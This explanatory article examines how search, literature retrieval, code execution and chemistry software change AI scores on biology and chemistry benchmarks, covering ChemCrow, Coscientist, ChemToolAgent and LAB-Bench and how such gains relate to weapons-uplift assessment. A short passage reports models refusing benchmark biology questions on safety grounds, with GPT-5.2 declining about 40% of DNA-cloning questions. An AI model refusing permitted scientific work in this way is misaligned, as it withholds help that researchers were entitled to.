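# How much tools raise AI scores on biology and chemistry benchmarks, and whether the gains extend to weapons

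## Tools, benchmarks and how a gain from tools is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, following patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. On its own, it answers only from what it learned in training and cannot look anything up, open a paper or check a sum. Since about 2023, researchers have connected these models to search engines, libraries of scientific papers, programming environments and laboratory software. AI researchers call these outside resources tools, and a model has tool access if it can use them during a task.

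Researchers measure how well a model does with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In biology and chemistry, the tasks range from answering exam questions to finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol or designing a piece of DNA. Tools raise many of these scores, some by a lot. These gains matter outside science too, because AI developers and governments use similar tests to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

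### The tool-call loop

When a language model uses a tool, it only writes a structured request. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the company's documentation for its Claude models, explains that other software carries out the request and the result is added to the conversation.

The developer first gives the model a list of tools and the format that each tool's inputs must take. The model reads the task and writes a request that names a tool and fills in the inputs. The scaffold (the software around the model that supplies its prompts and tools and runs it in a loop) runs the requested operation and adds the output to the prompt. The model then reads the whole text, including its request and the result, and writes either another request or a final answer. A model working in this loop is called an agent.

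One example task is to give the proportion of the letters G and C in a long DNA sequence. Without tools, the model has to produce a plausible number. With a code tool, it writes a few lines that count the letters, the scaffold runs them, and the model copies the result into its answer. The only information the model gets about the tool is its description and output, so a wrong output looks exactly like a right one in the prompt.

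The usual pattern for the loop comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model cycles through a thought, an action and an observation. The thought is text that stays in the prompt to guide the next step but changes nothing outside it. The action is a tool request, and the observation is what the tool returns. The tool was a deliberately crude interface to Wikipedia with three actions: the model could fetch the first five sentences of an article, jump to the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish.

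On FEVER, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, the loop scored 60.9% against 56.3% for the same model reasoning without tools, but on HotpotQA, where a question needs facts from two or more articles, it scored 27.4% against 29.4%. The researchers read 200 HotpotQA transcripts by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of the failures with them. But reasoning errors, such as getting stuck repeating a step, rose from 16% of failures to 47%, and useless search results made up another 23%. The model is long obsolete, but there is no reason to assume that tools have stopped replacing one kind of mistake with others.

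### Four kinds of tool

Each kind of tool makes up for a different weakness. Web search supplies facts the model lacks because they are newer than its training data or appeared too rarely in it to be learned. When the model can already answer the question, a search mostly adds delay, and Anthropic lists general-knowledge questions among the cases where tools are not suitable.

Literature retrieval helps a model answer questions about papers it has not read, or has read without retaining the relevant detail. How much it helps depends a good deal on the set-up. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a test on LitQA2, a set of biology questions that each typically require one specific paper. The testers asked the questions with and without a retrieval tool called PaperQA2, which raised scores sharply. They had loaded PaperQA2 with every paper in the LitQA2 dataset, so the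 right paper was always available, which is not guaranteed when an agent searches the open web.

Code execution, in which the scaffold runs programs the model has written, makes up for the model's inexact arithmetic and string handling. Models process text in chunks that often span several letters, which makes it hard to keep track of a DNA sequence thousands of letters long, where a single wrong letter makes the answer wrong. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) compared results on the same biology tasks with and without tools and found that calculation-heavy sequence tasks benefited especially.

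Specialist software performs operations that a language model cannot do reliably, such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) list this inability, wrong calculations and missing domain knowledge as the standing weaknesses of language models in chemistry. ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent, had 18 tools meant to address these weaknesses. Many specialist tools are trained prediction programs that make errors, so a score obtained with one depends partly on the tool's accuracy.

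The four kinds overlap in practice. A programming environment with an internet connection can search, download papers and install specialist packages, so "with code execution" may include any of these unless the tester says what the environment could access.

### The size of a gain and its margin of error

Call A0 the model's accuracy without tools and A1 its accuracy on the same questions with them, both as fractions of 1. Then

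tool gain = A1 − A0

share of errors removed = (A1 − A0) / (1 − A0)

The second figure is useful for comparing gains from different starting scores. A rise from 90% to 95% and a rise from 40% to 45% are both gains of 5 points, but the first removes half of the remaining errors and the other a twelfth. However, the figure becomes erratic when A0 is close to 1. It is also calculated as if a perfect score were attainable, which is not the case when the answer key contains mistakes.

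Now an invented example. A model answers 100 questions twice, once without tools and once with them.

| | Right with tools | Wrong with tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without tools | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Wrong without tools | 28 | 32 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The tools raised the score by 20 points, which removed a third of the errors (0.20 / 0.60). The table also shows that the model got 8 questions wrong with tools that it had got right without them, which can't be seen from the two averages.

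How far could the gain be luck of the draw in the questions? Score every question +1 if the tools gained it, −1 if they lost it and 0 if nothing changed. With b questions gained, c lost and n in all, the average of those scores is (b − c)/n, which is the tool gain again. Their spread gives its standard error:

standard error = sqrt((b + c) − (b − c)²/n) / n

In the example, b + c is 36 and (b − c)²/n is 400/100, or 4. The difference is 32, and its square root is about 5.7. Dividing by 100 gives a standard error of 0.057, or 5.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the gain is 20 points, plus or minus about 11, and a true gain anywhere from about 9 to 31 points would fit these data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general version of this formula. For right-or-wrong scores, it differs only in dividing by n − 1 instead of n at one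 point, which doesn't change the rounded result here.

The formula gives a narrower margin because it compares the two runs question by question. A reader who had only the two averages, 40% and 60%, would have to treat them as unrelated samples, and the margin would widen to about 14 points. The more the two runs fail on the same questions, the more pairing narrows the margin. If the tools had gained 20 questions and lost none, the gain would still be 20 points, but the margin would shrink to about 8. Publishing b and c takes a tester no extra work and lets readers do this calculation.

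Miller adds two cautions that apply particularly to biology benchmarks. Questions that come in groups, such as several about one paper or many from one template, carry less information than the same number of independent questions. In his examples, accounting for the grouping made the standard error up to three times as large. Models also answer differently from one run to the next, so running each question several times and averaging the results gives a more precise score. If question difficulty is spread evenly, asking four times instead of once halves the variance of a score. Further repeats help less and less because they don't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

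### What can distort the comparison

That arithmetic isolates the gain from tools only if the two runs differ in nothing else. The most discussed problem is answer leakage, in which the model scores higher because it found the benchmark's answers, or the text they came from, online. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, separate it from the older problem of benchmark questions in the training data. Leakage happens during the run, so keeping the questions out of training does not prevent it, and the benchmark's makers cannot guarantee that someone else's test is free of it. Answers memorised in training can make the measured gain too small, because they raise the score without tools and leave less for the tools to add, while answers found by searching can make it too large, because they raise only the score with tools.

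*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that finding benchmark material online inflates agents' scores by up to 4% on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard expert-written questions. The paper's own counts suggest a smaller effect. The agent it studied most closely, Tongyi DeepResearch, scored 15.4% on 149 of these questions with search off and 24.8% with it on. It retrieved a page containing both question and answer for three questions and got all three right. Those three make up 2 points, or about a fifth of the 9.4-point gain. The paper's detector caught 83% of such cases in a different, hand-checked set, so the true count may be a little higher. The 4% figure seems to be the gap between the overall score and the score on questions where the search returned no benchmark-related web addresses.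 That gap is a fair measure of inflation only if both groups of questions are equally hard.

Older medical benchmarks leak far more. Tongyi DeepResearch came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set drawn from medical exams. A high leakage rate does not necessarily inflate scores by much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another exam-based set, but it scored 97% with search off and 99% with it on, so leaked answers could raise its score very little. Limiting the agent to scholarly sources does not solve the problem either. Valyu, a research agent that appears to search curated collections, had no leaks on MedQA but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts it searches.

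What counts as leakage also depends on what the test is for. Finding the source paper is a shortcut on a reasoning benchmark, but not on a literature benchmark, where finding it is the task.

A second distortion comes from larger token budgets. An agent that searches, reads and tries again uses more time and many more tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) than a model that answers at once, and extra tokens raise scores even without tools. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), researchers mostly at the UK AI Security Institute ran Humanity's Last Exam without search or code. They allowed up to 5 million tokens per attempt, where published tests typically allow about 64,000, and let the models resubmit answers. Scores kept rising well past the usual limit. Comparing a short run without tools to a long run with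 them therefore attributes to the tools some of the gain that came from extra tokens. The researchers recommend matched budgets when comparing generations of models, and the same remedy works when comparing runs with and without tools.

Evaluations often switch on several tools at once, which makes it hard to tell which tool produced a gain. Laurent and colleagues gave their models both web search and code execution, so they could only infer that code was "likely" behind the gains on DNA sequences. They are probably right, but confirming it would take separate runs with neither tool, each tool alone, and both tools.

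Refusals are easier to miss. Models sometimes decline biology questions on safety grounds, and the tester has to decide whether to count a refusal as wrong or leave it out of the average. If 20 of the 40 wrong answers with tools in the invented example were refusals, leaving them out would change the score from 60 out of 100 to 60 out of 80, or 75%. The gain would rise from 20 points to 35, although the model solved no more questions. Counting refusals as wrong, however, can understate what the model is able to do when it answers. In Inspect Evals' *LABBench2*, a rerun of part of that benchmark, GPT-5.2 declined about 40% of 14 DNA-cloning questions, which lowered its score to 29%.

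In the same rerun, a second model marked the answers, and it also sometimes refused. On the literature questions, 9 of 168 answers went unmarked and were excluded, and the score on the rest was 80%. With all 168 counted, the score would be between 76%, if all nine were wrong, and 81%, if all nine were right.

Readers can seldom check for these things. Angulo and colleagues had outside coders review 41 documents on AI evaluations. They report that 13% of the documents stated the elicitation budget, or how much effort went into getting the model's best performance. The coders often disagreed, so the figure is rough. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, with 28 criteria.

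### A benchmark score is not uplift

Uplift is how much better people do with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Measuring it requires human participants, preferably in a randomised controlled trial, where chance decides who gets the AI system. A benchmark only scores a model's own output on a fixed set of tasks.

Use of the term varies more than that definition suggests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND, a research organisation, applies it to any increase in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI institute has used it for help with real-world harm. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it has meant changes in performance between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison.

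Some researchers express uplift as a ratio. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) divides the performance of people with AI by the performance of people alone, so a ratio of 1 means the AI gave no help. The ratio makes different tasks comparable, but it can make a gain look large when few people succeed alone. A rise from 2% of people succeeding alone to 10% with AI gives a ratio of 5 and a difference of 8 percentage points, while a rise from 50% to 75% gives a ratio of only 1.5 and a difference of 25 points.

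Testers measure a tool gain by comparing a model with tools to the same model without them, whereas they measure uplift by comparing a person who has the model to a person who has only a browser. A model that scores 20 points higher with web search may therefore give its user no uplift, if the extra points came from pages the user would have found anyway. A model that gains nothing from tools because it already answers correctly without them could still help a beginner a great deal.

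Physical work widens the gap further. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a study of people doing lab work, argues that uplift is hard to measure because it is not well defined. It recommends recording success at several points along a protocol and noting how participants used the AI system, rather than relying on a single test of whether uplift occurred.

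## 2023 and 2024: chemistry agents with specialist tools

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within weeks two research groups had connected it to chemistry software. Their agents, ChemCrow and Coscientist, planned chemical syntheses and had robots run them, which a language model cannot do without tools. This early work is less informative about how much the tools improved the answers, because each group tested only a few tasks that it chose itself. In 2024, Yu and colleagues ran a larger comparison with an agent called ChemToolAgent and found very large gains on some chemistry tasks and probable losses on others.

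### ChemCrow

Chemistry programs often represent a molecule as a SMILES string, a line of text that spells out its atoms and bonds (ethanol is CCO). GPT-4 handled this kind of notation badly. In *ChemCrow*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) note that it could not reliably convert a molecule's systematic name into its structure, or even multiply two five-digit numbers, although ordinary software does both exactly. They gave GPT-4 a set of such programs and ran it in the ReAct loop of thought, action and observation. Their preprint described 13 tools, and their 2024 paper, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, described 18.

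Some of ChemCrow's tools search the web and the scientific literature, and others look up or calculate facts about a molecule, such as its weight, its price or whether a patent covers it. The reaction tools are the most specialised. One predicts what a set of starting materials will produce, and another works backwards from a target molecule to a plan for making it. Both call prediction models from IBM. A further tool sends the plan to RoboRXN, IBM's robotic chemistry laboratory, which takes instructions over the internet. ChemCrow can also run Python code, check a substance for hazards and ask its user a question.

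ChemCrow ran four syntheses on RoboRXN from requests as short as "Plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent". All four produced the intended compounds, which were the insect repellent DEET and three known catalysts. RoboRXN often rejects computer-generated procedures at first, for example because they specify too little solvent, and a chemist normally has to correct them. ChemCrow read the error messages and edited its procedures until RoboRXN accepted them. Bran and colleagues concede that someone with access to the same tools could probably have used them one by one and got the same result. On these four tasks, the agent mainly saved a chemist's time.

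They also used ChemCrow to look for a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light of a particular wavelength. ChemCrow cleaned a data set, trained a small prediction model on it and suggested a molecule that should absorb most strongly at 369 nanometres. When chemists made the molecule, it was new, but it absorbed most strongly at 336 nanometres.

### Chemists and GPT-4 as graders

To measure how much the tools helped, Bran and colleagues and a group of expert chemists wrote 14 tasks in synthesis, molecular design and chemical reasoning. ChemCrow and GPT-4 without tools both answered them. Four chemists rated the answers and strongly preferred ChemCrow's. In the preprint, which had 12 tasks, ChemCrow averaged 9.25 out of 10 for accuracy and GPT-4 averaged 4.79. For completing the task, ChemCrow averaged 9.62 and GPT-4 averaged 6.87.

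ChemCrow and GPT-4 differed mostly in factual accuracy. The chemists rated their reasoning about equally, as expected, since GPT-4 does the reasoning in both systems. Without tools, GPT-4 tended to give the wrong name or structure for a molecule, or to predict the wrong reaction. When asked how to make the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, it wrote a fluent plan that did not lead to atorvastatin. One step required a ring structure that the molecule did not have at that stage. ChemCrow looked up the structure, called the synthesis planner and proposed buying a compound one reaction away from the finished drug. It also priced the ingredients at $91 in total. Its answer was correct, though much less ambitious than what GPT-4 had attempted.

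GPT-4 alone did better than ChemCrow on easy tasks with well-known answers, such as making paracetamol or DEET, where it could rely on what it had memorised. ChemCrow was at a disadvantage on these tasks because it was instructed to favour tools over the model's own knowledge.

Bran and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the answers, in the role of a teacher marking two students. On average it gave ChemCrow and plain GPT-4 about the same score, so it could not distinguish ChemCrow's answers from ones that the chemists found plainly wrong. In the journal version, which had 14 tasks, it scored plain GPT-4 higher. Bran and colleagues explain that a model without the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to grade it, so it rewards answers that read well and look complete.

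For example, GPT-4 gave ChemCrow's atorvastatin answer a 9 and its own a 6. The ranking happened to be right, but GPT-4 took marks off its own answer for leaving out compound names and prices. It listed the synthetic route as a strength and missed the mistake that made the answer useless. Some of this is probably due to the prompt, which covered the thought process and whether the answer addressed the whole problem, but not whether the chemistry was correct. A grader with reference answers or tools might have done better.

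The gap in the chemists' ratings can't be read as an estimate of how much tools help across chemistry. The tasks were meant to test the use of chemistry tools, so they were likely to favour a system that had some. Plain GPT-4 had no web search, and a search engine alone might have closed much of the gap. The 56 ratings for each measure also covered only 14 tasks, though the gap in accuracy is too large to be explained by a few lucky tasks.

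### Coscientist

Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, describe Coscientist, which has a similar purpose but fewer specialist programs. A GPT-4 model called the Planner reads the user's request and can issue four commands. GOOGLE passes a question to another language model, which searches the web, reads pages and returns an answer. PYTHON runs code in an isolated environment. DOCUMENTATION searches equipment manuals, and EXPERIMENT sends instructions to laboratory hardware or writes out a procedure for a person to follow.

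The manual search compares meanings instead of matching words. The software converts each section of a manual into a list of numbers that represents its content, does the same with the Planner's query, and returns the sections whose numbers are closest. This let Coscientist use equipment missing from GPT-4's training data. For one experiment, it had to program a heating and shaking module released after the training data ended. Its first program used a command name that did not exist. It then searched the manual, corrected the name and ran the program. Chemical analysis found the intended products of both reactions it had attempted. A person moved the plates between machines but made none of the decisions.

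In another test, Coscientist used documentation to write instructions for Emerald Cloud Lab, a remote-controlled laboratory, in a programming language unfamiliar to GPT-4. The lab ran the code without errors, but an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample, so the measurement was flawed. A benchmark that scores only the code would miss this problem.

Boiko and colleagues compared synthesis planning with and without web search on seven common compounds, including aspirin, paracetamol and ibuprofen. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 and counted anything below 3 as a failure. GPT-4 with search got the top score in every trial for four of the seven compounds, and it was the only system to reach a 3 for ibuprofen. But it scored lower than some models without search on ethyl acetate and benzoic acid. Boiko and colleagues suggest that these two compounds are so common that the models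 could plan their synthesis without search. ChemCrow's results on paracetamol and DEET fit this explanation.

The scale makes the benefit of search hard to interpret. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 all mean that the chemistry is correct, and they differ only in how detailed the answer is. A model that finds a written procedure online can copy its quantities and steps, so part of the gain may be extra detail in answers that were already right. The researchers also acknowledge that the scoring was subjective. Search helped GPT-3.5 less, mainly because it often failed to follow the required output format.

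Coscientist's last task tested whether it could learn from experimental results. The researchers took two published data sets that give the yield of a reaction under every combination of conditions. GPT-4 chose a combination, received the yield and chose again, up to 20 times. They scored each choice as

normalised advantage = (yield − average yield) / (best yield − average yield)

A score of 0 means the model did no better than choosing at random, and 1 means it found the best conditions. If the average yield were 40% and the best 90%, a choice that gave 65% would score 0.5. GPT-4's scores rose from one attempt to the next, and it outperformed Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for such searches. Ten example yields in the prompt improved its first guesses but not the best result it reached. The researchers could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen the data sets in training,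 though its poor first guesses without examples are evidence against this.

### What the two groups said about misuse

Both groups discussed possible harmful uses of their agents. Bran and colleagues warn of a "significant risk of misuse of tools like ChemCrow" in the abstract of their preprint. When a user asks for a synthesis, ChemCrow automatically checks the molecule against international lists of chemical weapons and the substances used to make them, and stops if it finds a match. The journal version also warns the user when a molecule closely resembles a listed one and checks for explosives.

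The journal version is otherwise less cautious. Its abstract omits the warning, and Bran and colleagues argue that extensive safeguards "are not currently essential", because ChemCrow poses risks similar to those of its component tools, which people can already use separately. They would reconsider if new tools added notable risks. This argument is hard to reconcile with their claim that ChemCrow lowers the barrier for non-experts, which would mean that the combination gives a non-expert something the separate tools do not. They didn't test whether it does, because they compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 and not with people who had the same tools. They do note that non-experts may lack the training to judge its answers or to work safely in a laboratory.

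Boiko and colleagues raise concerns about illicit use and security threats, and their supplement includes a short study of dual use (the potential for both beneficial and harmful applications). They chose to withhold the full code, data and prompts until the United States has regulations on AI in science, and released a simpler version in the meantime. However, they say that others could reproduce their results with existing software for building agents, so by their own account, withholding the code would slow a capable developer only a little.

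### ChemToolAgent

Neither group had tested enough tasks to establish when tools help. For their comparison, Yu and colleagues built a new agent, first called ChemAgent and later ChemToolAgent. It had 29 tools, including 16 new ones and six from ChemCrow that they had repaired or improved. ChemCrow's web search, for example, had cut off long results and often lost the important part. The new agent could also search PubChem, a large public database of compounds, and predict properties such as toxicity and solubility.

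They tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without these tools on specialist tasks and general questions. The specialist tasks came from SMolInstruct, which covers 14 types of problem about molecules and reactions, with 50 questions for each type. The general questions came from three exam-style sets: 70 at school and college level from MMLU, 93 at graduate level from GPQA, and 223 from SciBench, which involves a lot of calculation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its last column shows how well a specialist program does without a general-purpose language model.

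| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude with tools | Specialist program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the product of a reaction | 12 | 78 | 22 | 80 | 78 |
| Suggest starting materials for a product | 0 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Convert a structure to its systematic name | 0 | 70 | 2 | 70 | 54 |
| Convert a systematic name to a structure | 0 | 64 | 10 | 68 | 68 |
| Predict whether a drug has a side effect | 44 | 70 | 62 | 68 | 70 |
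| MMLU chemistry | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 | – |
| GPQA chemistry | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 | – |
| SciBench chemistry | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 | – |

The gains on reactions and names are very large. GPT-4o's score on reaction prediction rose by 66 points, with a margin of error, calculated from the two averages, of about 15 points either way. Even if GPT-4o had used the tools and missed all six questions it got right without them, the margin would be only about 19 points. Claude's rise from 62% to 68% on side effects is a difference of only three questions out of 50, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o gained 26 points on the same task, but the questions were yes-or-no and it started at 44%, which is no better than guessing.

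On reactions, the agents' scores are almost identical to the specialist program's. The language models had to recognise the type of question, pass the molecule to the right tool and copy out the result, and both did this well. The gain from tools here is therefore close to the tool's accuracy minus the model's accuracy without it. This is also why GPT-4o and Claude score about the same on reactions with tools, even though Claude was 10 points ahead at predicting products without them. The 42% on starting materials probably understates how useful the answers were, because the scoring required an exact match and there is often more than one reasonable way to make a molecule.

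The agents beat the specialist program at naming structures because their tool searches chemical databases first and makes a prediction only if that fails. ChemCrow scored 2% with either model because none of its 18 chemistry tools performed this conversion. It came close to the new agent on reaction prediction, with 72% and 70%, because it had a suitable tool for that task.

A specialist tool can also leak answers if its developers trained it on the test questions. Yu and colleagues trained their own property predictors only on SMolInstruct's training set, but they could not inspect the training data of IBM's reaction tools. SMolInstruct's developers had earlier retrained the same type of model on the training set alone, and it scored about as well as ChemToolAgent. Leakage can therefore explain little of the gain on reaction tasks.

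### Losses on exam questions

On MMLU and GPQA chemistry, both models scored 6 to 10 points lower with tools. Each difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so none is convincing alone. All four are declines, and if they were independent, they would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. But both models answered the same questions, so the differences aren't independent, and chance agreement is somewhat more likely than that.

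Yu and colleagues also ran ChemCrow on the same questions and found stronger evidence that tools can lower scores. With GPT-4o, ChemCrow scored 43.3% on MMLU chemistry, 37 points below GPT-4o without tools. With Claude, it scored 17 points below Claude without tools on GPQA chemistry. Both drops exceed the margin of error, the first by far. A poor set of tools can therefore clearly make a good model worse at chemistry exams, but the evidence that ChemToolAgent's better tools do so is only suggestive.

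The MMLU losses would be smaller on a full set of MMLU chemistry questions. To save money, Yu and colleagues dropped the questions that every model answered correctly in early runs, and removing questions on which the systems agree makes the remaining differences look bigger.

Tools did not lower scores on every general test. Claude gained 5 points on SciBench, apparently because it often used Python for the calculations, while GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Claude's gain is also within the margin of error, but a gain would be expected on questions that depend largely on correct calculation.

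Adding five solved problems to the prompt to show how to use the tools also helped. Claude's MMLU score with tools rose from 70.0% to 82.9%, above the 78.6% it got with five examples and no tools. GPT-4o's score with tools rose from 71.0% to 75.7%, still slightly below its score without them. Examples made little difference to either model when it had no tools. These changes are uncertain because there were only 70 questions, but they suggest that at least some of the loss came from how the models used the tools, and that better instructions can recover it.

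### Where the errors came from

Yu and colleagues had a chemistry expert review the wrong answers ChemToolAgent gave when using GPT-4o. On the specialist tasks, the expert attributed over 99% of 102 errors to the tools. Mostly, the agent had chosen the right tool and used it correctly, but the tool's prediction was wrong. On MMLU chemistry, over 90% of 64 errors were reasoning mistakes, in which the agent's general approach was sound but it made a small slip along the way.

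One question asks what will be left if 1.0 gram of rubidium reacts with 1.0 gram of bromine. Two rubidium atoms react with each bromine molecule to form rubidium bromide. The agent used Python to convert the weights into moles, the unit chemists use to count particles, and correctly got 0.0117 moles of rubidium and 0.0063 moles of bromine molecules. It also correctly calculated that this much rubidium would use up 0.00585 moles of bromine molecules.

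There is more bromine than that, so the rubidium runs out first and about 65 milligrams of bromine remain. The agent wrote down both figures but concluded that the bromine would run out first. It also didn't check whether the leftover amount was above the 0.10 milligrams specified in the question. Python did the arithmetic correctly, but the agent compared the two numbers without a tool and got the comparison wrong.

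Another question was about the frequencies at which carbon atoms respond in a 600-megahertz magnetic resonance instrument. The agent used Python to multiply by 600, but carbon responds at about a quarter of the instrument's stated frequency, so the answer was about four times too large. Again the code ran correctly. A code tool removes arithmetic errors, but the model still has to set up the problem, and here it did so incorrectly.

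Tools occasionally introduced errors on exam questions. When asked which of four elements has the lowest electron affinity (how readily an atom takes on an electron), the agent ran a web search. The search service, which uses a language model to summarise its results, returned silicon, and the agent gave that answer instead of the correct one, calcium. The agent had already written out the general trend across the periodic table but did not check the search result against it.

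Yu and colleagues offer two explanations for the losses on exam questions. An agent has to understand the problem, choose tools and interpret their output while its prompt grows longer, which may make reasoning errors more likely. Tool results may also be wrong or conflict with what the model has learned. Both explanations are plausible, and Yao and colleagues had seen a similar rise in reasoning errors when they gave a model access to Wikipedia. But the expert classified only the agent's failures. GPT-4o without tools also got about a fifth of the MMLU questions wrong, and showing which mistakes the tools caused would require classifying those errors in the same way.

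The agent never had to use a specialist program. It could answer directly, and one of its 29 tools passed a question to the underlying language model. In principle it could therefore have matched the plain model on every exam question, but it did not reliably identify the questions where the specialist tools would not help.

### Whether the pattern holds for newer models

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now old, and developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering and to use tools more competently. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested specialist tools more recently in *The limits of bio-molecular modeling with large language models*. Their benchmark has 26 tasks about molecules and proteins. On four of them, they compared DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.1-8B with and without tools. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training),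 and Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion.

In two of the four tasks, the model predicts a number, either a molecule's solubility or the energy released when it dissolves in water. The other two are yes-or-no questions about toxicity and whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. The tools came from a program that predicts these same properties, so a model only had to call the right function and report its output.

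Both models improved with tools on all four tasks. They improved more on the numerical tasks, where some answers without tools were wildly wrong, than on the yes-or-no questions. With tools, the two models performed about equally well, each ahead on two tasks, although without tools DeepSeek-V3.1 had ranked second of 13 models across the whole benchmark and Llama-3.1-8B twelfth. Extra training on biological and chemical text improved Llama only slightly further.

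This matches what Yu and colleagues found with GPT-4o and Claude on reactions, but across a much larger difference in model size. When a tool returns the answer directly, the choice of model matters little, as long as the model can operate the tool. The result does not extend to tasks where the model has to decide what to calculate or combine several results. Each task also had only 43 to 119 molecules, so "about level" is a rough description.

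The absolute scores may also overstate how much the tools help. The program labels its solubility and energy predictions with the names of AqSolDB and FreeSolv, two public data sets from which Xu and colleagues also drew their questions. If its developers trained it on those data sets, its training data included some of the answers. That would inflate the gain for both models but would not undermine the finding that they ended up with similar scores.

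The study's evidence on reasoning comes from models without tools and is mixed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model trained on worked reasoning, ranked first on the dissolving-energy task and on general text questions. But it produced no valid molecules when asked to suggest starting materials for a product, and it ranked seventh overall. In one transcript, it reasoned fluently about a molecule's structure but misidentified the molecule. Longer reasoning does not seem to replace a program that reads the structure correctly, at least in a model of this size.

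Xu and colleagues ran their general questions only without tools, so their results don't show whether stronger reasoning models still lose points on chemistry exams when they have tools. Yu and colleagues gave two explanations for the earlier losses. If the losses came from handling too many tasks in a long prompt, they should shrink in models trained for that kind of work, and the benefit of five worked examples is some evidence for this. If they came from accepting wrong tool output, a newer model will avoid them only if it checks that output against its own knowledge, which the older agent failed to do with silicon and calcium.

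## 2024: literature search and sequence tools in biology benchmarks

The chemistry studies compared models with and without tools but did not have people do the same tasks. In 2024, FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, published LAB-Bench (the Language Agent Biology Benchmark), which included human scores. FutureHouse also built agents that used tools on two parts of the benchmark, and these agents matched or beat biologists on questions about scientific papers and DNA sequences. By 2025, newer models were beating experts on several biology benchmarks without tools, so the 2024 gains may not hold for current models.

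### LAB-Bench and its human scores

According to FutureHouse's announcement of *LAB-Bench*, most science tests at the time measured knowledge. FutureHouse wrote 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight parts to measure whether a model can do the everyday tasks of research.

| Part | Task | Tools needed? |
|---|---|---|
| LitQA2 | Find a detail in the body of a recent paper | Yes |
| SuppQA | Find a detail in a paper's supplementary files | Yes |
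| DbQA | Look up entries in biological databases | Yes |
| SeqQA | Interpret or manipulate DNA, RNA and protein sequences | For many questions |
| FigQA | Interpret a figure supplied as an image | No |
| TableQA | Interpret a table supplied as an image | No |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in an altered laboratory protocol | No |
| CloningScenarios | Plan or interpret a multi-step DNA-cloning experiment | Helpful for many questions |

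FutureHouse tested the models without tools, whereas people could use a browser and anything else except AI chatbots. It reported that every model scored far below people on nearly every part of the benchmark. FutureHouse expected the right tools to raise the models' scores a lot on the four parts that needed them. Missing tools do not explain the low scores on the other parts. On FigQA, for example, nearly all models scored close to chance because they were bad at reading images.

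In some ways the questions were easier than real research. The models received each figure as a separate image and each DNA sequence as text in the prompt, so they didn't have to find either. Laurent and colleagues, who built the benchmark, later described this as a concession to the models of the time. The multiple-choice format also lets a model rule out unlikely options and guess. OpenAI later wrote an open-answer version of ProtocolQA for its own tests.

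Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, explain how FutureHouse obtained the human scores for LitQA2. The nine participants had, or were studying for, a PhD in biology or a related science. They had up to a week for each 20-question quiz and could use internet search and their institutions' journal subscriptions. FutureHouse asked them not to use AI tools but could not enforce this. It paid them for each question they completed, plus a bonus for each correct answer, for a total of roughly $50 to $100 an hour. The participants gave 266 answers to 248 questions, so most questions were answered by only one person.

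FutureHouse also ran a later round of human testing, in which several people scored above 90% on questions where earlier participants had averaged 66%. Websites had copied part of the benchmark from GitHub, so a Google search brought up the answers. Skarlinski and colleagues discarded the affected results. Leaked answers can therefore inflate a human baseline as well as an agent's score.

The human baseline for CloningScenarios is the weakest. FutureHouse expected each of the 41 questions to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes, and participants often decided they weren't worth the effort. FutureHouse warns that the human score may be unreasonably low, so a model that beats it may not outperform a biologist who tries. This matters because CloningScenarios and other parts of LAB-Bench are now among the most common public tests in AI developers' assessments of biological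 risk, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

### How PaperQA2 answers a question

LitQA2 was designed to require retrieval. Its 248 questions are about obscure findings in recent papers, such as which of several gene editors works best for a particular mutation in human T cells. Each answer has to be in the body of the paper, not the title or abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. FutureHouse used LitQA2 to develop PaperQA2, the successor to PaperQA, an agent that was already answering questions from papers in 2023.

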